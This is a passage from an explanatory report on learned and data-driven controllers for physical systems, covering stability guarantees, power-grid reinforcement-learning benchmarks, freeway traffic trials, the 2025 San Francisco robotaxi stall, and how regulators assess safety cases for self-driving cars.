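The hardest cases both have a = 1.3. If b is 1.02, the input acts weakly and k must exceed 0.3/1.02. If b is 1.22, it acts strongly and k must stay below 2.3/1.22. The safe range for k therefore shrinks from 0.2–2.2 to about 0.30–1.88. If the gusts continue, the plant stays in a band around its target instead of settling on it. At a disturbance of 0.76, no k is safe for every plant that fits the readings. One such plant has b = 1.15 and needs k above 0.83. Another has b = −0.67, so the same input pushes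 it the opposite way, and it needs k below 0.83.

Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, solved this problem for systems with many states and inputs. Their method finds a controller that stabilises every linear system consistent with the data, whenever one exists that does so with a single Lyapunov function shared by all those systems. They tested it on a simulated unstable system with three states and two inputs, using 20 time steps per dataset. It produced a stabilising controller from all 100 datasets at the lowest noise level and from 73 at the highest. For the other 27 it returned no controller, which is safer than returning one that fails to stabilise the system.

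They also simulated a fighter aircraft and measured how strongly noise disturbed the output they wanted to keep steady. Lower values are better, and a designer with perfect knowledge of the aircraft could reach 1.000.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Result from 750 time steps of data |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.007 |
| 0.05 | 1.146 |
| 0.5 | 3.579 |
| 1 | No controller found |

A robust guarantee depends on the assumed noise limit as well as the data. When van Waarde and colleagues tightened that limit by about 10% at a noise level of 0.5, the result improved from 3.579 to 2.706. They could check that the tighter limit held because they had generated the noise themselves. An engineer with a real aircraft has to justify the limit some other way, and if it is too low, the guarantee may be false.

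### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Probabilistic designs replace the hard limit on disturbances with a probability distribution. Suppose the disturbances in the example are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Each has a 95.4% chance of staying within 0.1, so the chance that both do is 91%. The range from 0.30 to 1.88 then holds with 91% confidence.

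In return, the probabilistic approach benefits more from extra data. An engineer who repeats the first reading 100 times can average the results and cut the typical error in a by a factor of ten. But averaging works only if the disturbances are independent. If a steady wind adds 0.1 every time, the average settles at 1.3, and the engineer grows more confident in a wrong value. A robust design would allow for every a from 1.2 to 1.4, including the true one, however many readings the engineer took. The robust approach is therefore better suited to disturbances that may be persistent or hostile, and the probabilistic one to sensor noise that engineers have measured and understood.

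Gaussian processes extend the probabilistic approach to unknown curves, estimating the curve along with a standard deviation that normally grows where data are missing. Schoellig and colleagues simulated a car on bumpy ground with a speed limit and a gap in the terrain data. A controller that used only the best estimate broke the limit. Planning to stay two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations but made the drive less efficient, and new measurements inside the gap recovered some of the efficiency. The standard deviation can also be wrong, as when the researchers assumed the wrong kind of curve and got narrow error bands around a bad estimate.

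### Nonlinearity and drift

The fundamental lemma assumes that the effects of different inputs add up. Tyres do not meet this assumption near their grip limit, where turning the wheel twice as far does not produce twice the sideways force. A weighted sum of recorded drives may then describe a drive that the car cannot perform. Designers can use a linear approximation near the current state and refresh the data as the car moves, or include known nonlinear terms in the calculation. Some of these methods have stability proofs, but the proofs need extra assumptions about the system being controlled.

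Drift is a change in the plant after the recording, for example when a drone picks up a parcel. If b in the example rises from 1 to 1.23, a controller with k = 1.8 becomes unstable, even though 1.8 was within the robust range. With k = 1.1, b could rise to almost 2 without causing instability. A design near the middle of its range tolerates more drift, but the original proof no longer applies if the plant leaves the set of systems that fitted the data.

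Drone researchers create such changes deliberately. *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation* (2026) describes flights of a small quadcopter with a screw mounted on top to alter its mass and balance. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), a similar drone flies in wind of up to 5 m/s from fans, and the system validates each updated model before using it for control. Both set-ups measure the drone's position with motion-capture cameras, which a delivery drone would not have.

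### Tests on inverters and cars

These methods suit inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, because manufacturers seldom know the grid their inverters will connect to. According to *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025), conventional controllers tuned for an oversimplified grid model can perform poorly or become unstable. In early applications, data-enabled predictive control only added a signal to damp oscillations. *Quadratic Regularization of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2020) extended it to synchronising the converter with the grid and regulating the converter's power.

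Graf, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware*, used a related method that compresses the recording in advance into a fixed formula for the next six time steps. They fed random inputs to a 3 kVA inverter on a test bench and recorded 500 data points. A microcontroller costing about $10 then ran the controller 100 times a second, taking 3 milliseconds per calculation. With 500 points, the uncompressed method did not fit in the chip's memory, and with 50 it took 100 milliseconds per calculation. When the researchers raised the requested power to 30% of the inverter's rating but capped the current at 20%, the controller kept the current within the cap and delivered less power than requested.

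They then connected a 25 kVA inverter to the Munich distribution grid and stepped the requested power from zero to 80% of its rating. The output followed the request without overshoot, though with a small error in reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without delivering energy. The method's theory assumes a linear, unchanging system, and a real grid is neither, but Graf and colleagues conclude that this one was close enough to linear for these tests. The results are encouraging, but they cover only a few step changes on one grid and do not guarantee stability. The team has not yet tested faults or unbalanced phases.

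*Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) tested how a car's controller performs when its data come from the wrong conditions. 1:18-scale cars drove around a 12-metre track on rubber tyres and on the same tyres covered with a slippery film. The controller used recordings from the tyre condition being tested, from the other condition, or from both, in three runs of five laps each.

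| Source of the recordings | Slippery tyres: median error | Slippery tyres: lap time | Rubber tyres: median error | Rubber tyres: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tyres | 1.5 cm | 9.51 s | 1.1 cm | 9.84 s |
| Other tyres | 3.0 cm | 9.30 s | 0.7 cm | 10.35 s |
| Both | 1.6 cm | 9.62 s | 0.9 cm | 10.17 s |

On slippery tyres, the controller with rubber-tyre data overestimated the grip, and its error doubled. The table shows no apparent harm from using slippery-tyre data on rubber tyres, but the car also drove about 5% slower, which made the line easier to follow. Pooling the data worked nearly as well as using the right data, because the car's recent motion usually indicates how much grip it has. In simulation, the prediction errors were largest when a manoeuvre began or the friction changed, before the recent motion reflected the new grip. On a real road, the friction would change like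 this when a car reaches a patch of ice.

Beerwerth and colleagues also simulated a full-sized car on the Nürburgring, a track that was not in the data. With speeds capped at 20 m/s, as in the recordings, the car followed the racing line with an error of 8.8 cm. Without the cap, 68% of the planned lap was faster than anything recorded, and the controller failed.

### The difference from deep reinforcement learning

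Deep reinforcement learning also produces a controller from data, but by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Schoellig and colleagues compare the closed-loop guarantees of the main families of methods, and list those for reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic". A high average reward shows that the network did well in the situations it met, but there is no theorem by which that reward, or the number of training runs, implies that the plant will be stable.

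Methods based on the fundamental lemma have theorems that guarantee stability under certain conditions. Before switching the controller on, engineers can calculate whether the inputs were varied enough, but they have to argue that the plant is linear and that the noise stays within the assumed limit. These methods suit a narrower range of tasks than deep reinforcement learning, which can train drones to race and robots to walk. In those tasks the plant is strongly nonlinear, so a linear guarantee would hold only near one operating point.

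Engineers can add guarantees to a trained network by using a safety filter, verifying the network separately, or restricting the network itself. Suppose the example plant runs with u = −1.2x + f(x), where f is a neural network that outputs zero at x = 0. The next state is then f(x). If the network is designed so that its output never changes by more than 0.9 times the change in its input, the deviation shrinks by at least 10% at every step. This guarantee holds for any training method, including reinforcement learning, but it requires a and b to be known. The restriction may also rule out the aggressive manoeuvres that made reinforcement learning attractive.

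## What happens when learned controllers act on power grids and traffic networks?

A stability guarantee for one controller can fail once others act on the same system. Suppose the voltage on a street is 10 volts too high, and a home battery removes 80% of the deviation at each step. The deviation falls to 2 volts and then to 0.4. If three identical batteries respond to the same reading, together they remove 240% of the deviation. It goes from 10 volts to −14, then to almost 20, then to about −27, and the swings grow until something disconnects. Each battery's maker could have correctly proved that its controller is stable when it is the only one on the street.

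Faults also spread through a network. When a power line fails, its load moves at once to neighbouring lines and can make them fail too, which engineers call a cascade. Shutting down a grid is not a safe fallback, and restarting it can take hours or days because most power stations need electricity to start. Road traffic can stop, but blocked roads delay ambulances.

### Frequency balance and the N-1 rule

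Power generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. If consumption is higher, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value of 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America or 50 in Europe. If the spinning machines hold enough energy to supply full demand for H seconds, a shortfall of a fraction s of demand initially lowers the frequency f by sf/(2H) per second, because the energy is proportional to the square of the frequency.

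With H at 5 seconds, a 10% power shortfall in Europe lowers the grid's frequency by half a hertz per second. After two seconds the frequency reaches 49 hertz, and automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. No human operator can respond that fast, so simple automatic controllers handle these events, and most research on learned grid operation concerns slower decisions. But demand is changing faster. Data centres can change their consumption sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to AZoM.

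The main protection against cascades is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a city. Each carries 80 MW, which is within its limit. If lightning takes out one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. Protective equipment disconnects one of them, the last line is overloaded with all 240 MW and disconnects too, and the city loses power. The N-1 rule allows the three lines to carry only 200 MW in total, because any two must be able to carry the full load. A controller that checks only whether present loads are within each line's limit can miss this danger.

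Voltage changes can also spread a cascade. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, generators disconnected themselves as the voltage rose, which made it rise further. When many devices follow the same rule, they can turn a small disturbance into a large one. In July 2024, a fault on a line in Virginia caused a series of voltage dips, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power at almost the same time. Neither event required a learned component.

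After the data-centre incident, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, formed a task force that October and issued a formal alert in September 2025 (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). According to the American Public Power Association, NERC now proposes mandatory standards for large computing loads.

### Where grids use learning now

Most learned components in grid control rooms produce forecasts or recommendations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning for forecasting and for making recommendations to operators. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded largely by utilities, has presented applications that manage alarms, display weather, automate planning studies and help schedule power stations (EPRI, 2026).

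California's grid operator already uses software agents in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by OATI, the company that built them. The agents review equipment outages each night, answer questions about operating procedures and alert staff to problems. *Market Insight*, by the consultancy Verdantix, finds that AI use is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

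A forecast affects the grid indirectly, because operators use it to decide which power stations to run. In a region that uses 80,000 MW, a 3% error is 2,400 MW, the output of about two large nuclear reactors. Operators hold reserves for such errors. But if they size those reserves from the forecast's usual accuracy, a cold spell unlike any in the training data could cause an error large enough to exhaust them.

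Direct control is more common at the edges of the grid, where software adjusts heating, cooling or batteries. The research organisation RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe. In the model, software that automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Moving demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices. A single building has little effect on a grid, but thousands running the same software could respond together, like the three batteries.

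### Learning to run a test grid

The best-documented attempt at more direct control is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE, the French transmission operator, helped start in 2019. Contestants write programs, called agents, to keep a simulated grid running. An agent can change the output of power stations, which is expensive, or reroute power by switching, which is nearly free. Lines, generators and customers connect at substations, and splitting a substation's connections into two separate groups changes the paths the power can take. A substation with seven connections has 55 usable arrangements, and some substations in the larger test grids have more than 65,000.

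In the first competition, agents could control a 14-substation grid only by switching. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) compares two of them with an oracle, a reference solution whose score of 100 marks an upper bound. Over ten scenarios, the two agents averaged about 72 and 43.

The 2020 competition attracted more than 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tracks, one in which an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines and another in which the share of renewable energy varied. Each agent ran 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps. It scored 0 for a week if it survived only as long as a program that did nothing, 80 if it completed the week, and up to 100 if it also cut costs. No agent earned any of the points for cutting costs, and a team from the Chinese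 company Baidu won both tracks with 59.3 and 51.1 points.

In some weeks, every agent failed. This happened in nine weeks on the track with the opponent, nearly all in winter, when consumption loads the lines more heavily, and in seven weeks on the other track, all with renewable shares of 27% or 32%. Only the 32% share was outside the training range of 10% to 30%, and only slightly, so distribution shift cannot explain all the failures.

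Learning also deserves only part of the credit for these results. On the renewables track, an expert system came second with 49.3 points, less than two points behind the winner. It simulated a fixed list of 200 useful switching actions and chose among them. Every agent in the top ten on either track, learned or not, simulated its candidate actions before choosing one. The competition gave the agents a nearly ideal model of the present grid for these simulations, although they did not know what would happen next. A real control room has to estimate the grid's present state from measurements.

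Larger grids have proved much harder for standard methods. For *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with several grid operators to build a benchmark, and tested common reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated months. This table gives the average share of the month that PPO, a widely used algorithm, kept the grid running when it could choose from 50 switching actions.

| Test grid | PPO alone | PPO that acts only when a line is above 95% of its limit | PPO that also restores the original layout when loads are normal |
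|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, random line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The two simple rules, borrowed from human operators and earlier competitors, helped more than changing the learning algorithm usually did. But no algorithm kept the larger grids running for more than 29% of the month. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours, so longer training might improve the results.

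They also trained a version of PPO with explicit penalties for overloading lines. On the 14-substation grid, it overloaded lines more severely than the versions without penalties, probably because it never learned to run the grid well. Including a limit in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the controller will stay within it, whereas a shield blocks actions that would exceed it.

The best recent result on the small grid comes from combining learning with search. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for board games. Before acting, the program simulates many sequences of switching actions, and a neural network can guide it towards promising ones. Over four-week scenarios, a program that did nothing survived 10.5% of the time on average. DQN, an older learning algorithm, survived only 1.1% of the time, which is worse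 than doing nothing. The best version of PPO reached 91.8%, and the AlphaZero method reached 98.4%.

The search mattered more than the learned guidance, since the program still survived about 90% of the time without a neural network to guide it. The program also did best with a simple reward for survival and learned fastest when its only input was the line loads. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not enough and that a reliable system needs some rules from grid engineering.

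Even an average survival rate of 98.4% would be poor for a real grid. If failures came halfway through a scenario on average, about 3% of the four-week scenarios would end in a collapse, or one every two and a half years. The average makes these collapses look less serious than they are. The test grid is under far more strain than a normal one, so this is not a forecast for a real network.

These benchmarks also test N-1 security only indirectly. Many agents wait until a line is close to its limit. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that most of the successful methods it reviews intervene only in hazardous situations. In the example with three lines at 80 MW, an agent that acts only when a line reaches 95% of its limit would do nothing, even though the next lightning strike could black out the city. Marchesini and colleagues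 want future benchmarks to check the loss of every element instead of a random selection.

### Checking a proposal before anyone uses it

A system on trial at two European grid operators is built around this check. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes the software, developed by Elia Group, which runs transmission grids in Belgium and Germany. The software looks for switching plans for the next day that relieve overloaded lines. The potential savings are large, since Germany spent €2.9 billion managing congestion in 2024, mostly by changing how much power stations produce.

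The software uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to promising plans, combines them and keeps the best. It has no learned component, but a neural network could replace the genetic algorithm in proposing plans, and the same checks would apply. On the larger of the two grids, there are more than 10¹⁹ combinations of up to three substation changes and two disconnected lines. The software searches them using a simplified power flow calculation that can evaluate tens of thousands of plans per second.

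That calculation is too rough to guarantee that a plan is secure, so a second program recalculates selected plans with the full equations. It first simulates the 20 outages that looked worst in the rough calculation and drops any plan that does badly. It then simulates every outage on the list (752 on the larger grid) for the remaining plans before operators see them.

These checks leave out short-circuit currents and dynamic stability (whether generators stay in step after a fault), so operators have to study those themselves if necessary. Staff in Germany have about 45 minutes for this part of the planning and staff in Belgium have less than 30, so Westerbeck and colleagues limit the software to 15 minutes. A slower program would leave staff too little time to review what they approve.

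Reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance, so a trained agent could propose a plan much faster. Westerbeck and colleagues point out that this approach suits situations that resemble the training data. A poor proposal in an unfamiliar situation would waste time, but the physical check could still reject it. The check depends on an accurate grid model and on forecasts of tomorrow's demand and wind.

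### RAND's simulation of many operators

Checking one proposal at a time does not show what happens when many companies use AI at once. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, simulates this. In its model, generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much to buy for their customers. Each operator seeks its own profit, but all pay a penalty when production and consumption don't match.

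At each step, the model picks one operator, which may change its decision unless a communication fault has cut it off. The operator chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(Tu), where u is its payoff from that option and T sets how strongly it favors higher payoffs. Bad choices are therefore rare but possible. If Tu is 7 lower for one option than for another, the operator is about 1,100 times less likely to pick it. If the same choice comes up 1,000 times, there is still a 60% chance that an operator picks the bad option at least once.

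The researchers gave some operators one of four advantages that AI might bring: a wider range of options, faster decisions, more reliable communication, or a stronger preference for the best option. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, with between one and about a dozen AI-equipped operators of each kind. Only the wider range of options caused a decline. Operators without it could consider only small changes to their current decision.

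The model scores the whole grid on a scale whose best value is close to zero. With one or three operators of each kind using AI, the average final score was about −15,000. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs fell to a much worse equilibrium, at about −4.5 million when every operator had the full range of options. None of the all-AI runs that reached this equilibrium recovered.

The decline occurred because an operator with the full range of moves can occasionally make a change too large for the next one to offset. Small moves limit the size of errors, so the next operator can usually correct them. Limiting everyone to small moves prevented the collapse but gave a final score of about −970,000, well short of the best. Tapia and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the range of AI decisions, but note that a somewhat wider limit might give a better score.

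In the model, the operators without AI steadied the grid because their moves were small. RAND's popular account of this work instead attributes the decline to those operators struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the operators in the model don't try to understand anything.

The model also contains no learned component. It represents AI as a longer list of options for the same random choice, whereas a real system might avoid the rare, very bad options or have limits that rule them out. The model does not include overloaded lines or cascades, it tests only one decision rule, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they started from. It is therefore weak evidence about how AI will affect real grids, but it does illustrate why a successful trial with a few users cannot show whether a system will remain safe when everyone adopts it.

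### A hundred cars on a Tennessee freeway

In traffic, a few controlled vehicles may be able to steady all the others. Traffic jams can form without an accident because drivers overreact to the car in front. If each driver enlarges a fluctuation in speed by 3%, a fluctuation of 1 km/h grows to 19 km/h after 100 cars, and some drivers have to stop. If every twentieth car is controlled and halves the fluctuation instead, the 19 cars before it enlarge the fluctuation by a factor of 1.03¹⁹, or 1.75. The controlled car reduces this factor to 0.88, so the fluctuation shrinks with each group of 20.

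Researchers tested this in Arizona with about 20 cars on a circular track, and a single controlled car largely removed the waves. The CIRCLES consortium, led by American universities with car makers and Tennessee's transport department, then tested the idea on a public road. In November 2022 it ran 100 cars with modified cruise control, each with a human driver, in the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Cameras on poles recorded traffic along about four miles of the freeway.

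Nathan Lichtlé, Kathy Jang and colleagues at Berkeley trained one of the controllers, a neural network, by reinforcement learning in a simulation built from recorded drives on the same road. It used only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, so the cars did not need to communicate. Limits on the gap kept the car from following too closely or leaving so much room that other drivers would cut in.

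In simulation, controlling fewer than 5% of cars cut energy use by up to 20% in the heaviest congestion. On the road, the researchers reported a trend of 15% to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. They estimated this from the camera images and a model of fuel consumption, and had no identical rush hour without the controlled cars for comparison. The result is promising evidence that the method works in real traffic, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The trial was also far too short to measure an effect on crashes.

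In March 2024, Yuhang Zhang and colleagues at Vanderbilt University and Tennessee's transport department began using reinforcement learning every day to set variable speed limits on 17 miles of the same freeway, Interstate 24. The 67 signs lower the limit ahead of a jam so that drivers reach it more slowly. Hand-written guards enforce the department's rules, and up to 98% of the time they left the learned choice unchanged. By the end of April, the system had made about 10 million decisions. This is strong evidence that engineers can run a learned controller on a public road within fixed limits, but the low rate of intervention doesn't show whether the system reduced crashes or delays.

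Google's Green Light project uses learned models of traffic to recommend new timings for traffic signals, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. In 2023 Google reported early results from about 70 junctions in 12 cities, with up to 30% fewer stops. The 30% figure describes the best cases, and an average would be more useful.

Railways offer less field evidence for learned control. In 2020, conventional planning methods beat the best reinforcement-learning entries in Flatland, a competition in scheduling simulated trains that the Swiss railways helped create. Signalling already keeps real trains apart, so a bad learned schedule would mostly cause delays.

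### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

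The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A queue of this kind builds up with little warning. Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive four. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 12 a minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 12 minutes for an assistant. If some of these cars block others that then also ask for help, the backlog grows faster.

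Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, but problems arose because thousands of cautious decisions relied on the same few people. The stalled cars also blocked each other, and clearing them may require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. That is hard for a system that treats every car as independent.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the regional BART trains and the city's light rail also had to reduce service, so robotaxis were not the only part of the transport network that depended on the grid. But unlike a train stopped on its own track, a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance on the street. The mayor had to call Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed.

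Waymo told its fleet to pull over and then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also began an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also means fewer human checks. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks and damage roads at the same time, so a fix for dark signals would solve only part of the problem.

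To find this failure in testing, Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet, its remote assistants and a citywide power cut together. A test of one car at one dark junction would have missed it. The N-1 rule offers a model for fleet-wide tests, because it starts by removing something everybody relies on.

### Assurance in the power sector

Grid companies usually try new software away from the live grid first. For example, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's control-room facility. Developers can also feed a system live data without letting it act, and compare its advice with what the operators did. Neither kind of trial fully shows how operators will behave once they rely on the advice.

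Operator approval is the next safeguard, but it works only if people have the time and information to disagree. The remote assistant who wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus was also there to catch mistakes. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect a check of each proposed action against the laws of physics. It makes sense to use both, because the operator may know something missing from the model, such as a crew working near a line.

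Utilities have no common method yet for judging whether an AI system is ready for such use. EPRI started SAFERai.power in 2026 to create one. According to T&D World, more than 25 organisations are founding members, including NERC, large utilities, Microsoft and Nvidia. They plan to produce a list of risks and safeguards, templates for evidence, and an open-source assessment tool.

The central document will be a risk file for each important use of AI. EPRI's *SAFERai* describes a file that covers the system's purpose, data, limits, test results, human oversight and incidents, and states which changes require a new assessment. The supplier provides evidence about the product, and the utility provides separate evidence about how it has set the product up. This separation is sensible because a good forecasting tool becomes dangerous if somebody lets it operate switches. Requirements become stricter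 as a system moves from advice to supervised action and then to autonomy.

The initiative has not yet shown that its method finds dangerous systems. Pilot evaluations are scheduled for the second half of its first year, and the full toolkit is due in 2028. In its public description, the initiative emphasises individual uses of AI, though it recognises that the effects of actions in one area can spread to others. The RAND and San Francisco examples suggest that assessors should also examine what happens when many companies, or thousands of devices, use the same product.

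Other guidance is more general. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) gives utilities a five-step process that begins with what the business needs. In its principles for AI in the equipment that runs industrial plants, the US cybersecurity agency CISA asks operators to understand the technology, consider whether to use it at all, set up governance, and build in oversight and safeguards. Wills summarises these principles for power companies in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*.

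Knuckey warns in the trade publication RTO Insider that without a definition of reliable AI, the industry may bring random behaviour into systems designed to be predictable. A neural network's repeatable errors are also dangerous. NERC's standards already require operators to keep the grid secure, whatever software they use, but do not specify how to test a neural network.

Regulators often don't know where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will also compare their procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

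The European Union has gone further and written duties into law. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the design, keep automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The company that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it and must monitor how it works. Suppliers of these infrastructure systems may carry out the required conformity assessment themselves.

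The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Their reach will depend largely on what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property, which could cover a learned controller that switches power lines. Its preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A tool that only forecasts demand may fit neither description, even though operators use its forecasts to plan the next day's generation.

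## How do regulators approve self-driving cars?

The EU's AI Act leaves cars mostly to separate laws on vehicle approval. In the EU, Britain and Japan, a government authority examines each new model before its maker can sell it, a method called type approval. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the government investigates if something seems wrong. Both methods developed around parts that an inspector can measure, such as brakes and headlamps. Safe driving in traffic is much harder to measure, so regulators increasingly ask makers for a safety case.

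### One claim in a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Suppose a robotaxi approaches marked crossings at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its maker claims that, for any kind of pedestrian who is on the crossing when the car is 20 metres away, the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 1,000. The maker argues that this follows from three narrower claims:

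| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car can stop within 20 metres | With a half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 17.5 metres. Track tests confirm the braking. |
| The detector finds the pedestrian by 20 metres | It missed nobody in 3,000 recorded approaches that the maker did not use for training. |
| The car always brakes after a detection | Engineers have proved this for the braking software. |

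By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if a reviewer finds that only 30 of the recordings show a wheelchair user, those 30 show only that the miss rate for wheelchair users is below about 1 in 10. The evidence then no longer supports the 1 in 1,000 claim for wheelchair users, even though the car has no recorded misses.

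Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The maker could answer it by recording about 3,000 approaches to wheelchair users, or by adding a lidar guard that brakes for any obstacle without having to recognise it. Leaving wheelchair users out of the claim would not help, because the car will still encounter them.

### What the main standards add

Four standards shape most safety cases for self-driving cars, and regulators draw on them although they are not laws. NHTSA expects companies that seek exemptions from its vehicle standards to submit a safety case and refer to the relevant international engineering standards, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

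ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that loses power or a programming error in the brake controller. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A robotaxi has no driver to take over when something breaks, which raises the grades. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, cites the 2018 edition in its comments to NHTSA.

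ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A working camera may fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun, or a neural network may not recognise a wheelchair user. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including conditions they did not know about at the start. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, used the same term in an open letter of July 2026, in which he complained that driverless cars were interfering with police and other emergency workers.

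UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, specifies which topics a safety case must address, what counts as support for a claim, and how an independent assessor should review the case, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies the two ISO standards to learned components. It covers how developers set safety requirements for a network, choose and check its data, test the network and monitor it in use. In the crossing example, it would have prompted the maker to specify how many wheelchair users the recordings should contain. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard.

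### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The work took about ten years, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because its members belong to two different treaties.

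CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules do not cover driver-assistance systems. They therefore do not apply to a Tesla whose driver has to supervise it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, warns that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention to the road.

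UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements:

- The maker runs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks over the system's whole life, and auditors check it.
- Test environments, including simulators, meet criteria for credibility.
- The maker demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case sets out this demonstration.
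- The maker monitors the cars after release and reports on their performance, and each car records safety data.
- The system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *ADS* (2026), a page from GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN vehicle rules. This suits learned components, because a developer can train a network until it passes any fixed set of tests. But it leaves the authorities much more to judge for themselves. Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, according to a British paper of September 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

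The industry also objects to some of the draft's absolute wording, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that no driving system can guarantee this when something blocks its sensors or another road user behaves unpredictably, and prefers a ban on unreasonable risk. The draft also required a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance pointed out that the nearest agent may be far away. However, in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision, which is a strong argument for keeping the car still at least until somebody has checked under and around it.

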